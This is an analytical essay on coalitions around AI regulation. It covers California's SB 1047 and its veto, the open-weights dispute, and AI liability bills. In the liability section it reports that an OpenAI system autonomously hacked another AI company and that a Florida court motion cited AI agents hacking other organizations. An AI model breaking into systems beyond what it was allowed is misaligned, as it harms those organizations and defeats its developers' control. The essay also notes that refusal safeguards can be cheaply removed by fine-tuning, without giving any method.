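OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create legal uncertainty, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried. At least one academic paper wrongly lists OpenAI as a supporter. Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, and Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They could believe in the danger and still oppose this bill, but their belief made it harder for other opponents to dismiss the danger as fiction. The Chamber of Progress nevertheless told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the threats were "imagined".

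Many of the companies' allies objected to regulating the technology before anyone had misused it. The *Floor Alert* that the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sent to legislators compared the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around their engine. The final bill required only reasonable care, so the comparison exaggerated the duty. The Chamber had a better point when it asked whether a developer could ever be sure it had taken reasonable care while some chance of catastrophe remained.

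NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) made a similar case on behalf of groups "from across the ideological spectrum". They ranged from the Chamber of Progress, which calls itself center-left, to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would discourage investment and weaken the country's lead in AI.

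The opposition was unusual because it included Democrats in Congress. On August 15, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and five other California representatives urged a veto of the bill, although Wiener, who wrote it, was a fellow Democrat. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" the next day. Wiener was a possible candidate for her seat and so a possible rival to her daughter, but Pelosi told KQED that her criticism had "nothing to do with elections".

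The most detailed objections came from Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), who wrote to the Assembly's speaker on August 19. They argued that tests and standards for AI safety were too immature for such a law, that officials could better prevent biological and chemical attacks by controlling the physical materials, and that the bill would discourage developers from publishing their models. They wanted legislators to concentrate on proven harms such as scams and sexual images made without consent. They still would have supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and they praised the new requirements for public reporting. The Chamber of Progress also liked CalCompute, but no opponent dropped its objections because of these provisions.

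The August amendments had little effect on the opposition either. The California Chamber of Commerce acknowledged that legislators had addressed some concerns, including the threat of perjury charges for false certifications, but insisted that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill. NetChoice and its allies said the supporters were acting in good faith but still demanded a veto. Wiener had given up a proposed regulator and most penalties that would have applied before any harm occurred. In return, Anthropic, which had refused to support the bill, called it probably worthwhile.

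### The votes and the veto

The bill had its easiest vote before its opponents were fully organized. The Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21, and two Assembly committees followed with votes of 8–0 and 9–1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. After the August amendments, the Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. (The August totals are from Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the bill's full name. Astral Codex Ten gives 49–15 and 29–9.) The number of senators voting no rose from one to nine, although the bill had become easier on developers. At least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for it in the Assembly, according to the roll call from FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation.

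In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected most strongly to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He warned that this might give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models could turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. He wanted a law based on more evidence about how AI was developing.

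The complaint about cost had some merit. A state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year from 2027, but it could not have lowered the $100 million minimum, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the bill. The complaint about uses was weaker, because a general-purpose model can help to make a weapon even if most customers use it to write emails. Neither complaint explains why Newsom preferred no rule for the largest models to an incomplete one.

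Newsom also rejected two of the opponents' common arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

Before the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce had made almost the same argument as Newsom, although Astral Codex Ten argued that nobody really held his stated view, since opponents had spent months demanding protection for smaller developers. The Chamber's *Floor Alert* complained that the bill was both too broad and too narrow and would leave cheaper models "unchecked". The Chamber was not asking for stricter rules, but a governor who said he favored regulation could repeat its criticism.

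The blog instead blamed wealthy donors. Ron Conway, a technology investor and an ally of Newsom, had given $200,000 to help defeat the 2021 attempt to recall the governor, and reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. The blog also named the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as influential opponents. This shows that opponents had access to Newsom, but not that they changed his decision. Newsom also had an economic reason to listen to the industry. In his veto message, he pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

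Party politics may also have mattered. A Democratic governor who vetoes a Democrat's safety bill can expect to be accused of siding with business, but Newsom could point out that Pelosi and eight House members had asked for a veto. Lofgren publicly praised the veto.

In its August letter, Anthropic argued that the opposition had grown so large partly because the bill's supporters had been too slow to remove burdens that did little to prevent catastrophe. That could explain why "no" votes increased despite the amendments, but it is also possible that the opponents would have fought any version of the bill.

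These explanations are compatible. Newsom may have had real doubts about the threshold, and may have found them easier to act on because donors and prominent Democrats also opposed the bill.

### What the unusual allies added

The unusual allies probably added few votes. The bill got its largest Senate majority before SEIU California was listed as a supporter and before Musk commented on it. The employees and ParentsTogether Action wrote only after the legislature had finished and only Newsom's decision remained. SEIU may have helped in the Assembly, where it was listed before the first committee vote, but the voting records don't separate its influence from anyone else's.

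They did more for the bill's publicity and credibility. Actors could get attention that a research nonprofit could not. The employees made it harder to argue that only outsiders feared the technology. People like them had already influenced the debate in June, when Assembly staff opened their analysis with a letter from AI company workers warning about their industry. Musk's support weakened the claim that the bill's backers were simply hostile to technology. Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, according to Astral Codex Ten. Support was strong in both parties, but the poll doesn't show whether the allies contributed to it.

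Their access to the governor was less useful. Musk had endorsed Donald Trump in July and was feuding with Newsom in public, so his opinion probably carried little weight with the governor. SAG-AFTRA had a better relationship with Newsom, but it also wanted other things from him. On September 17, he signed two bills the union supported, which restricted the use of AI to copy performers. There is no evidence that the union agreed to stay silent on SB 1047 in exchange, and it kept supporting the bill. But Newsom could now veto SB 1047 having already given the union something it wanted.

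The alliance also lacked the votes to override a veto, which in California takes two-thirds of each chamber. The bill received 30 votes in the Senate, where 27 were needed, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the required 54. In practice the gap was wider, because many Democrats who will vote for a bill will not vote to overrule a governor of their own party. The legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979, and it did not try this time.

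After the veto, some safety advocates wondered whether they needed an even broader alliance. Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, asked whether they should join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation behind a single large AI bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, called that an "unholy alliance". He thought many of the actors backed the bill because they disliked AI, and noted that some of them didn't believe in catastrophic risk. He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the whistleblower and transparency measures and CalCompute, and became law without the audits.

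## The dispute over open model weights

Many of SB 1047's critics were researchers, startup founders and volunteer programmers who could never have afforded to train a model that the bill covered. They build on models that richer companies publish, and they feared that those companies would stop publishing them. The worry had a technical basis, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot do several things that a safety rule might require.

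### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that keeps its weights private decides who may use the model. It can filter requests, ban a customer who seems to be planning an attack, and correct or withdraw the model. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it had no practical way to separate users of a shared cloud service by nationality.

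Nobody can switch off published weights. The developer can take down its own download page, but the copies stay wherever people have saved them, and the developer usually can't tell who is running one or why.

Safeguards inside the weights don't last either. Developers train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it on examples in which it complies. In 2023, a team including Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can still often remove an open model's safeguards easily.

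A closed developer can therefore meet a duty to monitor a model or shut it down after release with some engineering work, while an open developer may have no way to comply. Duties that end at release, such as testing or publishing a safety plan, affect the two more similarly.

### Who defended open weights, and why

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. They included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, Cornell University, the physics laboratory CERN, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. The signers of an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto SB 1047 were just as mixed, and included startup executives, an investor, an Oxford lecturer and the head of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages for anyone to use.

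The academics mostly wanted access to the weights. Researchers need them to study how a model works internally, because a chat window shows only the model's answers. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute pointed out that some of this research is safety research.

Startups wanted a cheap model that no competitor could take away or make more expensive. The larger companies had more varied commercial reasons. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving a model away and could hurt rivals that charged for theirs. Andreessen Horowitz described itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers and held stakes in nearly 100 AI firms. AI News noted that Nvidia, IBM and Dell sell more computing power and services when customers have more models to run.

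Others distrusted concentrated power. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted a group called Freedom with AI, which saw the bill as "a play for regulatory capture" by big companies with closed models. OpenAI and Google, two of the biggest, also opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

One person can have several of these motives. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in August 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt academic and open-source work. She had also founded World Labs, a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The investment doesn't make her argument wrong, and many academics with no such ties agreed with it.

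The bill's $100 million threshold did little to divide these groups. The smaller ones had never planned to train a model that expensive. They wanted Meta to keep training such models for them, and the bill applied to companies like Meta.

### The shutdown duty

Startups that wrote to California legislators called the shutdown requirement a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered in June 2024 that open-source users could "rest easy", because the requirement applied only to models the developer controlled.

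The June text defined a full shutdown as stopping three things, which were the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all derivatives controlled by the developer. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out in August that the condition of developer control applied only to the derivatives. This was a fair reading of that sentence on its own, but the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer could have argued that the shutdown duty already excluded copies controlled by other people.

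The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), removed the doubt by also adding "controlled by a developer" to the covered model. It required developers to report incidents involving a derivative only if they controlled that derivative.

Andreessen Horowitz also objected to a built-in kill switch, comparing it to an encryption backdoor that hackers could find and use. This would be a serious flaw in a switch hidden inside the weights, but a company can shut down a model on its own servers without a hidden switch. The firm also feared that a planned advisory committee on open-source AI would only add to developers' burdens. The final text dropped the committee.

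### Responsibility for modified copies

The harder question was who should be responsible for a model after someone else had modified it. The trade association SIIA (2024) objected that developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. That was wrong even in June, because the bill put its duties on developers, and someone who modified an existing model counted as a developer only if they used a great deal of computing power.

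With the $10 million minimum that legislators added in August, the bill would have divided responsibility for a published model as follows.

| What someone does to the model | Who would have had duties for the result |
|---|---|
| Copies it unchanged | The original developer |
| Combines it with other software, or changes it without fine-tuning | The original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for $10 million or less | Not the person who fine-tunes it; unclear for the original developer |
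| Spends more than $10 million on fine-tuning, with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations | The original developer |
| Spends more than $10 million on fine-tuning, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | The company that fine-tunes it |

The bill was unclear about cheaply fine-tuned copies, which are the most important case because removing safeguards costs so little. In June, the definition of a derivative included any copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum to this definition too. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $200 was then neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one.

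This was probably a drafting mistake. The developer's safety protocol still had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and "removing safeguards". A court could also have found that the original model had "materially enabled" whatever the altered copy did. The clause also confused professionals. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech wrote that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations, but the bill set that number as the maximum.

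### Whether the amendments met the objection

The amendments fully resolved the complaint about shutdowns and set a clear threshold below which people who adapt models had no duties. The original developer still had to consider what others might do with its model, because the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model remained and also covered the risk from derivatives.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each model could help a novice make a dangerous virus if its developer had not trained it to refuse. The company with the closed model can point to the refusals, its filters and its power to ban users, and may well have taken reasonable care. The company that wants to publish its weights can't rely on any of these. It would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, show that the model's help added little to what an ordinary person could already find,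 or keep the weights private.

A company that publishes its model's weights faces the same legal standard as one that keeps them private, but it has fewer ways to meet it. To remove this difference, the legislature would have had to let a company publish a model that it knew could help cause mass deaths, so the bill's supporters had good reason to refuse.

Calling SB 1047 a "de facto ban" was still an exaggeration. R Street conceded in its letter that the bill would not ban any existing open model, and Meta's largest in 2024 had used less than half of the 10^26-operation threshold. R Street also predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. That is more plausible, but only if frontier models become dangerous and nobody finds safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The two sides disagreed about how likely that was and whether wide access would help defenders more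 than attackers, and no amendment could have settled either question.

### Europe's exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open models from some duties. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 waives both requirements for developers who publish the weights, the architecture and information about the model's use under a free and open-source license. These developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, so copyright holders lost little through the exemption.

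The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, even if the weights are open. Following a code of practice is one way to comply. In July 2025, the European Commission added guidelines under which a license doesn't count as open if it restricts use by the number of users. Meta's Llama licenses don't qualify because they required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

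Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model, such as by fine-tuning it, generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. SB 1047 used a similar proportion, setting its fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30 percent of its main threshold.

The exemption grew during the negotiations. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 exempted open-source components but expressly excluded foundation models, its term for large general-purpose models. That summer, Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI and others asked for lighter duties on open-source developers. In November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy went much further and proposed regulating foundation models only through company codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

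Mistral, a Paris startup that had published the weights of its first model that September, also wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of the models. Its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who owned shares in the company. The French government had its own reasons to want a national competitor to American firms, so it is hard to say how much Mistral changed the government's position.

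They lost on the main point, because the deal of December 2023 put binding duties on general-purpose models. The exemption was closer to what the open-source groups had requested than to what France had proposed. In February 2024, Mistral released its most capable model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled. Legislators who rely on one firm to speak for openness take a risk, because a company may publish weights while it is trying to attract users and stop once it has something to sell.

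### SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but it gives open developers less to object to. It contains no shutdown duty and no ban on risky releases, and its security provisions concern unreleased weights. Late amendments also removed models below the computing threshold from the bill and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A nonprofit that publishes models is therefore very unlikely to face the heaviest duties.

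The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, has no exemption for open weights either. It counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, and a frontier developer must publish a report on a model and its risks by the time it deploys the model. A company that first sells access to a model and later releases the weights may have to publish another report. The bill's duty to protect weights covers only "nonpublic" ones.

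The bill's strictest checks, which government-licensed outside assessors carry out, apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Almost no open-source group meets both thresholds, but Meta does.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. By default, the order would extend to fine-tuned and merged versions, and to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew about the order and acted together with them. A hobbyist who had already downloaded the weights could probably keep using them. The order would therefore be far more useful before the weights were published, and officials would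 need to learn about the danger before then.

### When the best open models are Chinese

In July 2026, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the leading American models. The model alarmed Silicon Valley and set off an industry campaign to defend open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). PPC Land wrote that parts of the Trump administration were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models.

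The campaign's main document was a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted roughly 25 signers on July 24, and by August 3 there were more than 270. Meta, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI signed, as did OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models. The letter warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few providers. Its signers included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the companies that Economic Security California Action had accused of controlling access to cloud computing.

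The signers conceded that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside testers will find flaws a single company would miss. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheaper competitors, so its opposition is more credible than that of a company the ban would have hurt. Instead of a ban, Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale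 copying of American models through their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He also doubted that wide access helps defenders most. He argued that in biology an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense takes years. The letter drew mainly on experience with software, where a defender can often send out a fix soon after finding a flaw, and that experience may not carry over to vaccines.

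Chinese models weaken the case for regulating only American developers. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If an American rule kept a dangerous model private, a foreign one with similar abilities might be free to download within the year. Hedlin concluded that the United States should make safer open models a national priority. Safer models would give law-abiding users a better choice but would not stop attackers from using less safe ones.

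American law has little power over model weights that people have already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argued that export controls can still work at some points in the chain but cannot restore control over published weights. Amodei accepted that safety testing would need to include China to be effective.

China's policy is unsettled. Xi Jinping called for more open source in July 2026, but in the same speech he asked for AI to be secure and controllable, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). By mid-October, Washington had not banned Chinese open models and was relying on narrower measures such as limits on government purchases, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

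### Where the two sides agreed

Public computing has been the easiest point of agreement. SB 1047's plan for CalCompute would have given researchers and startups access to machines they couldn't afford, and the 2026 letter called for the government to expand computing access for the same groups. Safety researchers and people who want alternatives to the largest companies both need this access. Neither side gives up much by agreeing, since a public cluster doesn't restrict anyone from releasing model weights.

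The two sides also overlap on evaluation. SB 1047 would have required safety tests that outsiders could repeat. The AI Alliance asked a California working group on frontier models for policies that encourage open access to evaluation methods, weights and research data. But it opposed New York's RAISE Act, partly because it found the bill's transparency requirements "vague and overly broad".

The 2026 letter praised "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", which Anthropic also wanted. But Anthropic wanted the tests to be mandatory and to take place before release, while the letter favored protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". When a model's weights are open, harm may be demonstrated after the developer can no longer do anything about it.

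Four days after the open-weights letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Some companies were represented on both letters. OpenAI signed the first, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the second (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The two requests are compatible for now, but they would conflict if pacing required a developer to hold back a model it wanted to publish.

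## The dispute over liability

The companies that signed the open-weights letter wanted legal protections tied to harms that had already happened. Lawsuits mostly work that way. After someone gets hurt, a court decides who should pay, and other companies take more care to avoid being sued. In 2025 and 2026, American legislators proposed some bills to make AI developers easier to sue and others to protect them from lawsuits.

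### Who pays when an AI system does harm

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself. A customer asks it to look for security holes in the customer's own network. The agent strays into a hospital's network and shuts down the patient monitors, and a patient dies. The patient's family sues the developer. This example is invented, but an OpenAI system did hack into another AI company on its own in July 2026, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

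Under negligence law, the family must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death. They might point out that rival companies stop their agents from leaving a customer's network. If the developer took every precaution a careful company would have taken, the family loses.

Under strict liability, being careful is no defense. Courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. If a court put the AI agent in that category, the family would still have to prove that the agent caused the death, but the developer's precautions wouldn't matter.

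Product liability, the law on defective goods, combines strict liability and negligence. Manufacturers are liable for production flaws, such as a cracked bottle, however careful they were. Claims about a bad design or a missing warning usually depend on whether the manufacturer acted reasonably. The family could argue that a safer design was practical, or that the developer should have warned customers that the agent might act in unintended ways. But they might first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product, because courts have often treated software as a service.

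A safe harbor protects a company that meets certain conditions from some or all of these claims. If the only condition were publishing a safety plan, a careless developer that had published one might owe the family nothing.

### The case for lawsuits, and its limits

Legislators can't write a detailed safety rule without knowing which precautions work, and their answer may be out of date within a year. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its model best and pays if it chooses badly. It also doesn't require a new regulator, which the industry could capture. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to make AI developers more liable.

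Liability works worst for the largest harms. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. A company that can pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt has an expected liability of only $100 million. It would save money by skipping a $300 million precaution that would remove the risk, even though the benefit to society would be more than three times what the precaution costs. If the catastrophe killed most of humanity, there might be no court left to enforce liability.

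Weil proposed in 2024 that courts deal with this by imposing extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident. Extra damages of $9 billion for that accident would add $900 million to the expected bill and bring it up to the full $1 billion. But a jury would have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that never happened, and experts disagree widely about those odds. The US Supreme Court has also said that such punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the harm itself. A state legislature can't change that limit, because the court based it on the Constitution.

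Causation would also be hard to prove. A terrorist who made a virus might have used two chatbots, a textbook and some laboratory training. The victims' families would have to prove that the attack depended on one model's help, and much of the evidence would be in the developer's records. If the terrorist ran an open model at home, the developer would have no records of its use.

Liability is also a risk for small developers, because a startup may have to spend as much on lawyers as a large company does, even if it wins the case. Legislators can use a threshold to exempt startups from a safety rule, as they tried to do in SB 1047. A general liability law without a threshold gives every software company a reason to oppose it.

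### Who wants more lawsuits and who wants fewer

Trial lawyers and bereaved families are the core of the alliance for more liability. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center both praised the AI LEAD Act, a federal liability bill, in statements published by the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Two weeks before the bill was introduced in September 2025, parents whose teenage sons had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Hawley.

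Yandle's theory fits this alliance well. The parents make the moral case, and the lawyers stand to profit because they usually take a share of what their clients win. But the lawyers' interest is fairly close to the public's here, since they earn nothing unless they can show that a company should pay.

Child-safety groups mostly join for the same reasons as the parents. Some safety advocates join because the law that makes a company pay for one death would also apply if a thousand people died.

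Developers and business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, oppose expanding liability for AI. Tort-reform groups, which campaign against what they consider excessive lawsuits in every industry, have the same interest. Some libertarians object on principle, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that two of Hawley's bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy.

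Insurers have mixed interests in the dispute, because more liability would bring them customers but also claims that are hard to predict. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) advised underwriters to keep up with the bills, but didn't report that insurers supported or opposed them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. The requests are a setback for advocates of liability, who hope insurers will charge careless developers more.

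### Two opposite bills in Congress

Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for suing: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, and a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unfairly waive a user's right to sue.

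Under the proposed law, individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue within four years. The law would also cover harms from before it passed, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg warned could be unfair to companies. It would override state law only where the two conflicted. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* called this a safety net of minimal protection, so it would work much like floor preemption.

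In their one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsors justified the bill mainly by citing the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots. But the bill's definition of an AI system also covers models that could help someone make a weapon, so in principle the bill would apply to a catastrophe as well. It would work mostly through the threat of damages, which is weakest when the harm is larger than the company can pay for.

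Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had introduced the opposite kind of bill in June 2025. The RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use them to serve clients. Her office argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. PYMNTS noted that the bill would override state liability law on this point.

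In return, developers would have to publish a model card, which usually describes a model's abilities, tests and limits, and a specification of how the model should behave. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, a developer could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to explain each redaction in writing. Safety researchers would benefit from these disclosures, but patients would be worse off, because someone harmed by a doctor's AI tool might be able to sue only the doctor. The liability protection applies only to professional services, so it would not affect claims by the families of teenagers who use chatbots at home or by victims of terrorism.

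Neither bill has made much progress. In April 2026, trackers still listed the RISE Act as introduced, and in August they listed the AI LEAD Act the same way. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included a similar duty of care in a discussion draft in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

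### Trading certification for protection

California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI models. The owner of a certified model would have received broad protection from claims over injury and property damage. The newsletter Material Tech objected that this would remove companies' main incentive to make a model safe before releasing it. A company that can choose its certifier may also look for a lenient one.

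The main backer of SB 813 was Fathom, a nonprofit that says its money comes from philanthropists, not corporations. The bill stalled in 2025. Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman planned to bring back a refined version in 2026 with a different kind of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

Other states have considered weaker versions of the same trade. Ohio's HB 628 would make courts presume that the developer of a verified model isn't liable, but a plaintiff could overcome the presumption, according to the Ohio Legislature's analysis. Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot program in 2026 in which up to five organizations will verify models. According to Fathom, a company that passes can use the result as evidence in a private lawsuit, which is much weaker protection than immunity. Virginia's new law only orders a study. The weaker versions are better for safety because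 a court can still consider whether a verified company was careless, but they give companies less reason to volunteer for verification.

### A shield for catastrophes in Illinois

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for the largest harms. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. Much as in SB 1047, the harm had to involve a weapon of mass destruction or a crime by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

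A developer would have qualified if it published a safety protocol, followed it before release, published a report on the model, and didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could have skipped the documents if it had already evaluated a similar model and didn't foresee any material difference in abilities or risks. A company that carelessly released a model could therefore have owed compensation if the model caused 99 deaths but nothing if it caused 100.

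Munis reported that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, and that an Anthropic lobbyist called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when the law deals with highly dangerous activities, and that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had caused such harm intentionally.

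In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbor. It said that it had testified for the bill to promote a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbor for approval. Miller (2026) quoted the testimony in *It's just a bill*. The explanation is hard to accept, because the bill contained almost nothing besides the safe harbor. It made publishing a protocol a condition of the safe harbor but did not otherwise require anyone to publish one. In April, an OpenAI spokesperson had also told Wired that the company supported the bill's approach.

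The bill never received a recorded committee vote, and on May 22 the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, which became law in July. An earlier version would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

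Other Illinois legislators wanted the opposite. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Rachel Ventura the day after SB 3444, set out product liability claims against AI developers for bad designs and missing warnings.

### What Europe withdrew and what it kept

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that directly addressed causation. A court could have ordered a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the company had broken a relevant legal duty, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output.

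In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It formally did so that October. Consumer groups had supported the directive, while industry groups called it unnecessary. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was guiding the directive through the European Parliament, complained that only large technology companies would benefit from the withdrawal.

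The industry groups had a point, because the European Union had already updated its product liability law in 2024. The new version, which applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. It also has its own rules on disclosing evidence and presuming causation. But it mainly covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so the withdrawal hurt people whom an AI system had unfairly refused a job or a loan more than victims of a physical catastrophe.

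### From harmed children to catastrophic risk

While these bills stalled, American officials and nonprofits started using older laws. In June 2026, Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI under a state law against deceptive business practices. His complaint focused on suicides, mass shootings and addicted children. *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* (Mak, 2026) compared the legal strategy to earlier cases against cigarette makers and social media companies.

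By September, Uthmeier had made his demands much broader, asking the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported that the motion cited AI agents that had hacked other organizations. OpenAI had paused training its most capable models, but it announced the pause before the motion became public, so this is poor evidence that the lawsuit worked. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

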